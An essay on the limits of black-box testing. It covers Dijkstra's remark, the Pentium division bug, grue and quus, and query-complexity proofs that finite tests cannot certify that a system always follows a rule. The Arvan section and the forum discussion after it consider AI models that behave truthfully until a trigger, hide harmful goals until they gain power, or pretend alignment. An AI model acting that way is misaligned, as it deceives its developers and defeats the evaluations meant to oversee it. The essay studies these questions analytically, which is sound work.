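# Why finite black-box tests cannot certify that a system always follows a rule

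## What it means to certify a rule by testing

Black-box testing means judging a system by its answers alone. A tester, who may be a person or an automatic procedure, submits inputs to the system and records its answers. Each submission is a query, and the finite list of queries and answers is the transcript. The tester sees no program code, no circuit diagram and, if the system is a neural network, none of the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Engineers check processors and software this way, and most published scores of AI models come from giving the model a list of questions and marking its answers.

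People often want to draw conclusions from such tests about inputs that are not in the transcript. "This circuit adds correctly" is a claim about every pair of numbers the circuit accepts. "This assistant never reveals the key" is a claim about every possible conversation with it. Both are worst-case properties, meaning that a single bad input anywhere in the stated domain makes them false. A worst-case property phrased with "always" or "never" is a rule-like property, or simply a rule, and an input on which the system breaks the rule is a failing input. A rule's domain usually contains far more inputs than the transcript.

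### Refuting, estimating and certifying

One failing input refutes the claim that a system always follows a rule, no matter how the tester found that input or how many tests the system had passed before. Anyone who doubts the result can usually repeat the query.

A system's failure rate is the probability that it fails on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as the questions that customers sent last month. Testing the system on a random sample from that distribution gives an estimate of the failure rate with a margin of error. For example, if the system passes all 1,000 tests in a sample, then by the "rule of three" we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

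To certify that a system always follows a rule, a tester has to conclude that no input makes the system break it, using a procedure whose chance of error is bounded for every system in a stated class. A low failure rate is not enough, because a system that fails on one input in a trillion still breaks the rule.

The best-known remark on the gap between refuting and certifying comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing a program serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from an argument about hardware, which people usually leave out when they quote him. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester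 who treats the multiplier as a black box can therefore only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra also considered why the untested cases matter, given that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications before it wore out. They matter, he answered, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. A programmer who writes "the product" wants to reason about products in general, not about particular factors, and that requires every multiplication to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to look inside the box and reason from the structure of the mechanism.

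Taken literally, "never" is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function accepts only finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all, and the transcript is then a proof. Dijkstra knew this. The multiplier also has finitely many inputs, but testing them all would take 10,000 years.

### A formal definition

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) states the problem mathematically. The system under test is a model f, which the tester may query but may not retrain, modify or look inside. An item is a single input to the model, such as a question. A task t consists of a probability distribution over items and a judge, a function that turns the model's output into a response L, for example 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The task risk,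 μ_t(f), is the average of L on the task.

A task family T contains every task that the claim is about. A capability, C_T(f), is any quantity that depends only on how f responds to the tasks in T. Under this definition, "never reveals the key" is a capability even though it isn't a skill. For addition, the family has one task for each pair of numbers (a, b), and the judge returns 1 if the model's answer differs from a + b.

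A testing protocol has two parts. The first is a rule for choosing the items I₁, …, Iₙ, which may use chance and may be adaptive, so that each query depends on earlier answers. The second is an estimator, which turns the transcript (I₁, L₁), …, (Iₙ, Lₙ) into an estimate Ĉ of the capability. Let F be the model class, the set of systems that the tester treats as possible before testing. The protocol (ε, δ)-evaluates the capability over F if, for every f in F,

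Pr( d(Ĉ, C_T(f)) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here d is the distance between the estimate and the truth, ε is the error the tester will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated chance of a larger error.

The most important words in this definition are "for every f in F". The probability is over the tester's random choices and any randomness in the model's answers, not over models. A tester who reports "no failing inputs" without making a single query is always right about flawless systems and always wrong about flawed ones, so this protocol fails the definition if F contains even one flawed system. This is true even if flawed systems have been rare in the past. To use that rarity, the tester has to add an assumption, for instance by leaving certain systems out of F, and someone then has to defend the omission.

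Wu and colleagues distinguish two capabilities that are easily confused. The risk profile is the list of task risks μ_t(f) for every t in T, each of which is itself an average. The worst-case risk is the largest of them (strictly, their supremum). Suppose that an adder for 32-bit numbers gives the wrong sum for exactly one of its 2^64 possible inputs. Its risk averaged evenly over all inputs is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but its worst-case risk is 1. For any deterministic system with pass-or-fail marking, the worst-case risk is either 0 or 1, so an estimate guaranteed to be less than ½ away from the true value would show whether the rule holds.

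Random sampling can estimate an average under a known distribution, regardless of how the system works inside. No comparable method exists for the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, even when F contains only small Boolean circuits, no black-box protocol can reliably count the failing inputs if it makes far fewer queries than there are inputs.

### Why not try every input?

Testing every case of 32-bit addition is just about feasible. Each of the two integers has 2^32 possible values, so there are 2^64 pairs, or roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, one machine would need about 585 years to test them all, and a thousand machines sharing the work would need seven months. A data centre could therefore certify a 32-bit adder by brute force, provided that the adder always gives the same answer to the same query. But doubling the length of the integers squares the number of pairs.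 For 64-bit integers there are 2^128 pairs, and the same thousand machines would need about 10¹⁹ years.

Testing every input is even less feasible for a language model. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, prompts exactly 20 tokens long. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10⁸³ years. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that no user would type. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, which would take more than 3,000 years to test at the same speed, and no language model runs nearly that fast. Twenty tokens is perhaps fifteen English words, and real prompts can run to many thousands of tokens.

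Many models also choose their output partly at random, so passing a test once does not show that a model will follow the rule every time it gets the same prompt.

### Which rules a finite record can refute

One failing input is enough to show that a system doesn't always follow a rule, but only if the tester can record the failure. This is generally possible when the system answers a question and stops. But some rules can be broken in ways that no finite record would show if the system keeps running, like an AI agent that works on its own for days.

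*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. It models an execution, one complete run of a program, as an infinite sequence of states. If a run ends, the sequence repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all of its executions belong to the set.

A property P is a safety property if every violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone afterward. Formally, if an execution σ is not in P, then there is some i such that every execution beginning with the first i states of σ is also outside P. The term is broader than its everyday meaning, and Alpern and Schneider's examples include serving requests in order of arrival. "The assistant never outputs the key" is a safety property. Once the last character of the key appears, the assistant has broken the rule and nothing it does later can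 change that, so a finite transcript can show that the rule was broken.

A liveness property is one that every finite run can still be continued in some way to satisfy. For example, "the agent eventually reports back to its operator" is a liveness property. A week without a report does not refute it, because the report could arrive tomorrow. In practice testers set a time limit, which replaces the rule with a different one. "The agent reports back within an hour" is a safety property, because once an hour has passed without a report, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

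Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is the total correctness of a program, which combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it eventually stops". The requirement that an agent always complete its task correctly divides in the same way. A test can show that the agent finished with a wrong result, but it can't show that an agent still working will never finish.

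There are also rules that no single run can break. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses its title term for requirements on the whole set of a system's executions. Its leading example is noninterference, a confidentiality policy under which the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. One run cannot show whether the policy holds, because that depends on what the low-clearance users would have seen without the secret commands. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also classes robustness as a hyperproperty. An AI example is the rule that a program for screening job applications gives the same score to any two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Either score may be reasonable alone, but if the program is deterministic, two runs that score such a pair differently refute the rule.

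Some hyperproperties are harder to refute. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service agreement that requires the mean response time over all executions to stay below one second. A tester who records a hundred slow runs has not strictly refuted it, because unseen runs may be fast enough to bring the mean below one second. If the agreement instead limits the mean within each execution, it becomes a property of single runs.

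### The Pentium division bug

In 1993 the chip maker Intel released the Pentium processor, which divided numbers faster than its predecessor, the 486. Under the industry standard for such arithmetic, the result of a division had to be accurate to the last binary digit that the format could hold. The Pentium broke this rule, and Intel and its customers took more than a year to notice.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, traced the fault under a microscope. The chip used a kind of long division that produced two bits of the quotient at a time, and it took each new digit from a table with 2,048 cells. Five cells that should have held the digit 2 held 0. Few divisions reached these cells because, given the way the chip stored its running remainder, an unlikely pattern of bits had to come up several steps in a row first.

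Intel's engineers found the error in internal tests in May or June 1994 and quietly revised the design. The public learned of it from the mathematician Nicely, who recounts the search in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011). Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) on several computers. On 4 October 1994, a Pentium and a 486 gave values for the same sum that differed by far more than rounding could explain. Nicely traced the discrepancy to one division, 1/824633702441, by repeatedly halving the range of numbers. Nicely then spent more than two weeks ruling out the compiler, the programming language and the circuit board, and on 22 October reproduced the error on a display machine in an office supply store.

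The discovery depended on having a second answer to compare with. That December, Gwennap pointed out in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that the chip gave no sign when a result was wrong. Nicely estimated that roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without any of them noticing the error. They had made an enormous number of queries, but few of these tested the chip because hardly anyone checked the answers.

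Intel's own study, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 30 November 1994), put the fraction of failing input pairs at 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. A test of a billion random divisions would have had about a 90% chance of finding no error. Assuming a thousand divisions a day, Intel estimated that a spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. Yet the total number of failing pairs was very large, about 3 × 10³⁷ of the 2.28 × 10⁴⁷ possible pairs in the chip's most precise format, according to Nicely.

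Intel's rate assumed random operands, and other assumptions gave very different rates. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made a competing processor, calculated one failure every 24 days for a busy spreadsheet user. Gwennap thought the figure indefensible, partly because it counted the same divisions again each time the spreadsheet recalculated. But the error rate did depend on the data. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) divided whole numbers below 100 after subtracting one millionth from each, and found an error of at least one part in a million about once every 400 divisions. In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt gave a range of error rates from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand.

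That argument was about averages, and it could continue because nobody knew how often people performed each possible division. But nobody could dispute that the chip broke the rule. Anyone using a spreadsheet on an affected chip could divide 4195835 by 3145727 and get 1.33374, when the correct answer begins 1.33382. In December, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of 475 million dollars.

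Pratt drew the lesson that even testers who try to exercise every part of a system will not write tests for table cells that the designers believe are unreachable. Random inputs do not depend on the designers' beliefs, so they have a better chance of reaching those cells, though here the chance was one in nine billion per attempt.

When Intel sent replacement chips, Nicely ran billions of divisions on them, including the dangerous bit patterns and the known failing cases, and saw no errors. This was good evidence that the old fault was gone, because people knew by then where it was. But a chip with a new fault elsewhere among the 10⁴⁷ input pairs could have passed the same tests.

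## Why the same answers fit many different rules

Inferring how a system will behave in untested cases from how it behaved in tested ones raises what philosophers call the problem of induction. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. The sun has risen every day so far, but there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't rise tomorrow. Replying that nature has always been regular doesn't help, because that reply uses past regularity to predict future regularity, which is the step that needs justifying.

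Hume's question, applied to testing, is whether the pattern in a transcript will continue. Two twentieth-century arguments make the problem harder by showing that any transcript fits many patterns, and that these patterns predict different answers to the next query.

### Grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a "new riddle of induction" using an invented colour word, "grue". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines an object as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. All the emeralds that people have examined so far are green, and they are also all grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first dug up after t will be blue.

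On this definition no emerald changes colour. The examined ones are always green, and the others are always blue. People often retell the riddle with stones that turn blue at time t, as Aaronson (2011) does in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, with a switch on 1 January 2030. In testing, the original version corresponds to a calculator that gets certain untried sums wrong, and the retelling corresponds to a program that starts to misbehave on a certain date.

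### Quus

Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, gave the problem an arithmetical form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, restate the example. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a function called quus:

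x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All your past sums agree with quus, so you cannot refute the sceptic by pointing to them.

The same problem arises if the person is replaced by a black box that accepts two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 possible pairs. A tester tries all 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57, and every answer is the correct sum. A device that computes quus would give the same answers to those queries but the wrong sum for all 6,751 remaining pairs.

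The tester can try 68 + 57. If the box returns 125, it does not compute quus, but it might compute a similar function that switches to 5 at 69 instead of 57. For every whole number k, there is a function quus_k that switches to 5 at k. If N is the largest number in the transcript, then every quus_k with k greater than N fits the transcript. If the box accepts whole numbers of any size, infinitely many of these functions fit the results of any finite set of tests.

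The deviation doesn't have to start at a threshold either. Suppose the box can output any whole number from 0 to 198. Then 1,336,698 functions match all 3,249 tests but get exactly one sum wrong (6,751 untested pairs, with 198 possible wrong answers each). In total, 199^6751 functions match the tests, including addition itself, and that number has 15,520 digits.

Real systems can also do well on short sums and badly on long ones. Barman and colleagues gave language models an explicit procedure for column addition and asked them to write out every step. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 82%. On 35-digit numbers, they got 39% and 0%. A tester who used only short sums would have thought the two models were fairly similar. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps, so a correct sum is weak evidence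 that the model carried out the procedure. This doesn't prove that the model reached the other 66 answers by an unreliable method, because the written steps are also just output.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that grue and quus illustrate has three premises:

1. The transcript is finite and leaves at least one input in the domain untested.
2. At least two rules fit every answer in the transcript but disagree about some untested input.
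3. Nothing in the transcript favours one of these rules over the other.

It follows that the transcript alone cannot tell the tester which rule the system follows.

Premise 1 is false when the tester tries every input, as would be easy with the 10,000 pairs above.

Premise 2 follows from counting the functions that fit the test results. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions with n possible inputs and k possible outputs. After a tester has seen the outputs for m inputs, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit, and at any untested input they divide equally among the k possible outputs. In their worked example, inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the tester has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, including about 15 quintillion for each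 possible value of f(0). Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. The remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits, because the added product is zero at all three tested inputs, and it gives f(0) = 9.

Premise 3 follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The theorem says that

odds of addition against quus after testing = odds before testing × P(transcript | addition) / P(transcript | quus).

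If both rules predict every recorded answer with certainty, the last fraction is 1/1. Testing then leaves the odds unchanged, whether the tester has made ten queries or ten million, so any reason to prefer addition has to come from outside the transcript.

### Not knowing the rule, and there being no rule to know

Philosophers have drawn two conclusions from these examples. The first is that a tester who has only the transcript cannot know which rule the system follows. The second, more radical conclusion is that there is no fact about which rule the system, or a person, follows. Kripke's sceptic, who argues for the second conclusion, accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition by "plus". *Machines of Meaning* (2024) reads Wittgenstein's paradox as implying that no such fact exists.

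The conclusion about knowledge is enough to establish a limit on testing. An engineer who tests an adder has already chosen the rule and wants to know whether the device's outputs match it, not what the device means by "plus". For a deterministic device, that question has a definite answer, even if nobody ever finds it out. The radical conclusion would make the engineer's question harder to state, because if nothing settles what anyone means by "addition", then nothing settles what the specification "always adds correctly" requires.

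Kripke's Wittgenstein offers a way out of the radical conclusion. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises the view as holding that a rule gets its meaning from public practice and shared standards of correction rather than from a private mental fact. On this view, 125 is the right answer because a community of people who add would correct anyone who said 5. That may establish what the rule requires, but it doesn't help predict what an untested device will output. Barman and colleagues make the related point that a practice can determine which answers are correct without explaining what ability produces them.

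### Simplicity and prior probability

The most natural reply to the sceptic is that addition is simpler than quus, so we should think it more probable from the start. With suitable starting probabilities, a modest number of tests can leave a tester almost certain. Suppose a tester gives addition a prior probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half over the quus functions, giving 1/4 to a switch at 1, 1/8 to a switch at 2, and so on. If the box passes all tests with numbers up to 56, the infinitely many surviving quus functions have a combined probability of only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

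A second tester, who assigns prior probability 1/2 to addition and 1/2 to the function that switches at 57, still assigns 1/2 to each after the same tests. Both testers have applied Bayes' theorem correctly and disagree only because they started with different priors.

Goodman argued, as Aaronson recounts, that what counts as simple depends on the language. If so, simplicity cannot show that the first tester's prior is the right one. Suppose "bleen" means blue before t and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and would find it a complicated colour. Addition can be made to look complicated in the same way. Suppose the basic functions are quus and a mirror function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and the true sum otherwise. Addition must then be defined as quus when both numbers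 are below 57 and the mirror function otherwise. Ebtekar and colleagues state the general point that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because there is always a code in which the most probable hypotheses have the shortest descriptions.

Aaronson responds that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect to make bad predictions. That is sensible advice, but a tester needs some knowledge of the world to follow it. Drawing that knowledge from past experience with other systems raises the same problem, because many different rules fit that experience too. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and a creature survives a day only if it gives the correct output for that day's input. After three days, all the survivors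 are right about the three inputs so far. If the original population contained every function equally often, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth day. Selection favours creatures that generalise only if the original population was biased towards them.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a learner should favour hypotheses that short programs can express, given all the information the learner already has. They prove that a predictor built this way can do substantially worse than a rival only if the rival's program contains extra information about the data. This guarantee limits the predictor's total loss over a sequence, but the predictor can still be confidently wrong at the first input where a rule like quus differs from addition, and one such input is enough to violate a worst-case property.

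A black-box tester may use a prior if the report states it as an assumption. But a high final probability is not a certificate in the sense defined earlier. The 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ figure is an average over all the devices the tester considered, weighted by the prior. If the device being tested computes quus, this procedure passes it every time.

### Entrenchment, dispositions and mechanism

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is an entrenched predicate, one that people have long used to make predictions, whereas "grue" has no such history. Buckner discusses this answer in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) and points out that, for all we know, our entrenched predicates reflect an accident of history. This weakness matters more when the system under test is a neural network. Networks that classify pictures can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered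 slightly to cause a mistake. Buckner reports that the features responsible for these mistakes are often ones that people cannot make sense of. A tester whose network labels a thousand cat pictures correctly will naturally conclude that it recognises cats, but the network may be responding to some other pattern that those pictures share and for which people have no word. Entrenched concepts can help a tester decide what to try next, but they are facts about human language and can't show which features the network uses.

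Another reply appeals to dispositions. Just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry, a calculator has a disposition to give a certain answer to 68 + 57 even if nobody ever enters the sum. This is a good answer to someone who says that there is no fact about how an untested device would behave. But it doesn't help the tester, who has to find out what the disposition is. Barman and colleagues ask how you know that you have a plus disposition and not a quus disposition.

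Knowledge of the mechanism is a much stronger reply. Suppose the tester opens the box and finds an ordinary adding circuit, which treats every column of digits the same way and passes a carry to the next. If one column works correctly for all its possible inputs, a short proof shows that the whole circuit does too. Computing quus would take extra parts to compare the inputs with 57, and the tester can see that there are none. This argument covers the untested sums as well as the tested ones. It still assumes that the components will go on behaving as they do today, so Hume's problem of induction remains. But that assumption is about transistors in general, which have been tested extensively, rather than about the unknown contents of one box.

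By definition, a black-box tester cannot make this inspection. The tester can accept the manufacturer's claim that the box contains an ordinary adding circuit and exclude everything else from the model class, but any certificate then depends on that claim being true.

### Arvan's argument about language models

The philosopher Marcus Arvan applied these ideas to AI in a paper in *AI & Society* and then in a popular article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025). The article compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both rules fit everything anyone could have observed before that date, so Arvan argues that no research could have shown which one a model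 had learned. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

Arvan concludes from this that safety tests give at best an illusion of safety. Arvan also concludes that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, fails for the same reason, since it too collects evidence from a tiny fraction of possible situations. The journal paper also claims that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because misaligned rules that fit the data always vastly outnumber aligned ones. Arvan recommends controlling AI systems as societies control people, by rewarding good behaviour and deterring bad.

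This is sound as an argument about black-box tests alone. It is the quus argument with a date in place of the number 57. The threshold of 57 is arbitrary, but Arvan gives a reason to take one kind of switch seriously. A model that has harmful goals and can reason strategically would do better to hide those goals until it has power.

Even so, "no research" is too strong for Arvan's own example. If a model gets the date from its prompt or a clock, the date is an input, so the tester can set it to 2030 and observe the model's behaviour. But the tester cannot try every possible trigger, meaning every input feature that might switch the model from safe to unsafe behaviour. Real power over humanity is an especially hard trigger to imitate.

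The claim about probability is mistaken, because infinitely many alternatives can have a tiny combined probability, as the example with halved priors showed. Counting the rules doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. The forum post *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises the same kind of inference in the debate about whether trained models will pretend to share their developers' goals. It points out that far more functions memorise the training data and behave arbitrarily elsewhere than generalise well. If counting functions showed which ones training was likely to produce, neural networks would hardly ever generalise, but in practice they do.

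Commenters on that post disagreed about where the counting goes wrong. One gave the example of fitting data points that lie on a line. Many programs memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere, but a huge number also compute the line, because anyone can pad the shortest such program with useless code. If a learner in effect picks programs at random, its chance of learning a function is the total probability of all the programs that compute it, which can be large for a simple function. There is some evidence that neural networks behave similarly. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings.

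None of this shows that trained models are safe. Another commenter pointed out that researchers understand the biases of deep learning poorly, and that these biases almost certainly have nothing to do with what humans want as such. A simple rule can also be harmful. The objection to counting removes Arvan's reason for thinking misalignment overwhelmingly probable, but it doesn't provide another estimate of that probability.

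### Does the argument prove too much?

If infinitely many rival rules made it impossible to trust a language model, they would seem to make it impossible to trust a pocket calculator too. This objection comes up in a LessWrong forum thread, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*. The thread does not mention Arvan, but its opening question has the same form as Arvan's argument. The questioner notes that every observation of gravity so far is consistent with gravity stopping next year, or the year after. We dismiss such theories because simpler explanations of nature tend to be right, but the questioner doubts that we can do the same for language models, whose learning algorithms can have complicated and unintended effects.

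One reply objected that the argument would imply nobody can ensure that a circuit divides numbers correctly, because testers cannot try every division. Yet after the Pentium recall, Intel adopted formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, and according to the commenter the company has not had another major recall over a design error in the decades since. The commenter also cited the software that steered the space shuttle's rocket nozzles, which NASA made reliable through strict control of every change as well as testing, and the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it, so programmers no longer have to find these errors by testing.

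The objection refutes the claim that reliable alignment is impossible in principle. The limit on testing still holds, and the commenter accepted that the argument might be a good reason never to trust tests completely. In all three examples, engineers got their confidence from a proof, a disciplined process or an automatic check of the program's text, rather than from a record of correct answers.

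The objection also applies to Arvan's dismissal of interpretability. If a model's weights are fixed, then the weights and the program that runs them determine how the model responds to every input, apart from any deliberate randomness. Someone who has the weights therefore has far more than a sample of the model's behaviour, but lacks a way to understand billions of numbers well enough to prove a rule about them. In practice, researchers instead observe how parts of the network respond to selected inputs, and to that extent Arvan is right that they are sampling again. But this is a limit of present methods, and the grue and quus arguments don't show that it is permanent.

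Another contributor to the thread agreed that permanent alignment is impossible, arguing that anything that can happen eventually will, but suggested that a failure might take longer than the remaining life of the universe. That is a guess about how often a system will fail, and it needs its own evidence, because a system that computes quus instead of addition could fail on the next query.

The calculator comparison is also limited, because engineers designed the divider to meet a written specification, using parts whose function they understood, and the proof could draw on both. A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, and nobody writes down what each weight is for. The commenter who raised the divider conceded that a dependable method for aligning superhuman AI would be far harder to develop than Rust's memory check. That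 check grew out of a paper published in 1987 and became practical for most projects only in the past decade or so.

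## The hidden-failure argument and its proof

The quus calculator shows that a box can pass thousands of tests and still break the rule on the next query. A short argument turns that example into a theorem about how many queries a tester needs, without assuming anything about priors or about which rules are simple. The idea is to compare a system that passes on every input with one that fails on a single input, and to work out what a tester must do to judge both correctly.

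### Changing one answer

Suppose a system accepts N different inputs and always gives the same answer to the same input. A judge marks each answer as a pass or a failure. Suppose also the tester is deterministic, meaning the first query is fixed and each later query depends only on the answers so far.

Let A be a system that passes on every input. The tester queries A on fewer than N inputs and gives a verdict. Pick any input x that the tester did not try, and let B be a system that fails at x but otherwise gives the same answers as A. Now run the tester on B. The first query is the same as before, because the tester has seen no answers yet. It isn't x, so B answers as A did. Each later query depends only on the earlier answers, so it is also the same and gets the same answer. The two transcripts are therefore identical, and the tester gives the same verdict on both systems. If the verdict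 is "flawless", it is wrong about B, and if it is "flawed", it is wrong about A.

A deterministic tester who is always right must therefore try all N inputs before declaring a system flawless. For the calculator that adds numbers from 0 to 99, 9,999 correct sums out of 10,000 are not enough. Mittal's *Decision tree complexity* presents the argument as a game against an adversary who answers every query with a pass and decides only at the end what the untried input will do. The adversary is just a way of explaining the argument, since B's behavior could have been fixed long before testing began.

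A tip about where to look doesn't help certify a flawless system either. In query complexity, a certificate is a set of answers that settles the question regardless of the remaining answers. One failing answer certifies that a system is flawed, so a tester with a good tip can finish in one query. The only certificate that a system is flawless is the complete list of N passes. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, prove that letting the tester make random choices does not reduce the worst-case number of queries for certification if the tester must never give a wrong answer.

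The argument so far assumes that the system is deterministic. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) drops that assumption and obtains a stronger version of Dijkstra's remark, one that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A system that can vary its answers may pass on an input once and fail on it later, so passes alone could not certify even a system with only one possible input. The rest of the argument assumes a deterministic system, which makes the tester's job easier.

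### Testers who toss coins

If a tester chooses queries at random, nobody can know the list in advance and place the failing input outside it. This reduces the number of queries needed, but not by much.

Suppose the tester makes at most q queries and must be right about every system with probability at least 1 − δ. On the flawless system A, the verdict is then "flawless" with at least that probability. Now choose x at random from the N inputs, independently of the tester's coins, and let B fail only at x. Whatever list of queries the coins produce, it misses x with probability at least 1 − q/N, and then the tester behaves exactly as with A. The probability of wrongly calling B flawless is therefore at least

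(1 − δ)(1 − q/N).

This is an average over the possible positions of x, so for some position the probability is at least as high. The tester can afford it to be no more than δ, which gives

q ≥ N(1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ).

This is half of all inputs if the tester may be wrong one time in three, about 95 per cent if the tolerated error is 5 per cent, and about 99 per cent if it is 1 per cent.

Mittal, in *Yao's min-max for randomized query complexity*, proves a lower bound of N/2 queries for an error of one third and mentions that 2N/3 queries are enough. Testing a random two thirds of the inputs finds a lone failure with probability 2/3. N/2 queries are enough if the tester can raise false alarms. The tester tries a random half of the inputs and, if none fails, says "flawless" with probability 2/3 and "flawed" with probability 1/3. This is wrong about a flawless system with probability 1/3, and wrong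 about a system with one failing input with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

### Why adaptive testing does not help

Adaptive testing works very well once there is a failure to study. Nicely's search for the faulty Pentium division was adaptive, but it began after two computers gave different results. Until the first failure, an adaptive tester is working through a fixed list of queries. Anyone who knew the tester's method and the outcomes of its random choices could write down that list in advance by assuming that every answer will be a pass.

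Reading the full answers instead of the pass marks doesn't change this, because B's answers match A's everywhere except at x. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a hidden region of failing inputs. If each input has probability ε of being in the region, then m adaptive queries all miss it with probability at least 1 − mε. When they all miss, the tester sees the same transcript as if the region did not exist.

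Many real faults leave clues, such as slightly wrong answers on neighbouring inputs. A tester can follow these clues, but can rely on them only by assuming that the model class contains no system like B.

### Small circuits and a block of failures

So far the model class has included every possible pattern of passes and failures. N inputs allow 2^N patterns, and a machine would need an enormous table to produce most of them. But Wu and colleagues show that even Boolean circuits small enough to build can hide a failure.

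A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into one output bit, and its size is the number of gates. With n bits, there are N = 2^n possible inputs. In the theorem, the circuit represents the pattern of failures by outputting 1 on failing inputs and 0 on the others. An engineer could make a correct adder faulty by attaching such a circuit, along with a few extra gates that flip the last bit of the sum whenever the circuit outputs 1.

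The tester has to estimate how many inputs fail, and the estimate may be off by as much as M. Theorem 3.10 of the paper covers the class of all circuits up to a certain size, where that size is at least some constant multiple of n. It states that for all sufficiently large n, if

T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

then no tester making at most T queries can estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, with probability at least 2/3, for every circuit in the class. The theorem covers testers who adapt and testers who toss coins.

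### Yao's principle

The proof first deals with deterministic testers. It then extends the result to testers who make random choices, using a principle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977.

A randomised tester could toss all its coins before the first query and then act deterministically on the results. It is therefore equivalent to a deterministic tester chosen at random.

The proof uses a table with a row for each deterministic tester and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if that tester is right about that system and 0 otherwise. If a randomised tester is right about every system with probability at least 2/3, then the average of every column, weighted by the tester's chance of choosing each row, is at least 2/3. The average of the whole table is therefore also at least 2/3 when the columns are weighted by any probability distribution over systems. The best row's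 average must be at least as high as the table's, so at least one deterministic tester is right with probability at least 2/3 about a system drawn from that distribution.

To prove a limit, it is therefore enough to find one distribution over systems on which every deterministic tester with T queries is right less than two thirds of the time. Every randomised tester with T queries must then be right less than two thirds of the time on some system.

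The University of Waterloo's *Minimax Principle* calls this the "easy (or even perhaps trivial)" direction of Yao's principle. The full principle adds that some distribution always gives the best possible limit, but proofs of impossibility don't need that. In one of the Waterloo examples, a network's points fall into two groups, with links only between the groups. The hard distribution sometimes adds one extra link at a random place. A tester who checks only a small share of the possible links will probably miss it, just as the tester above misses x.

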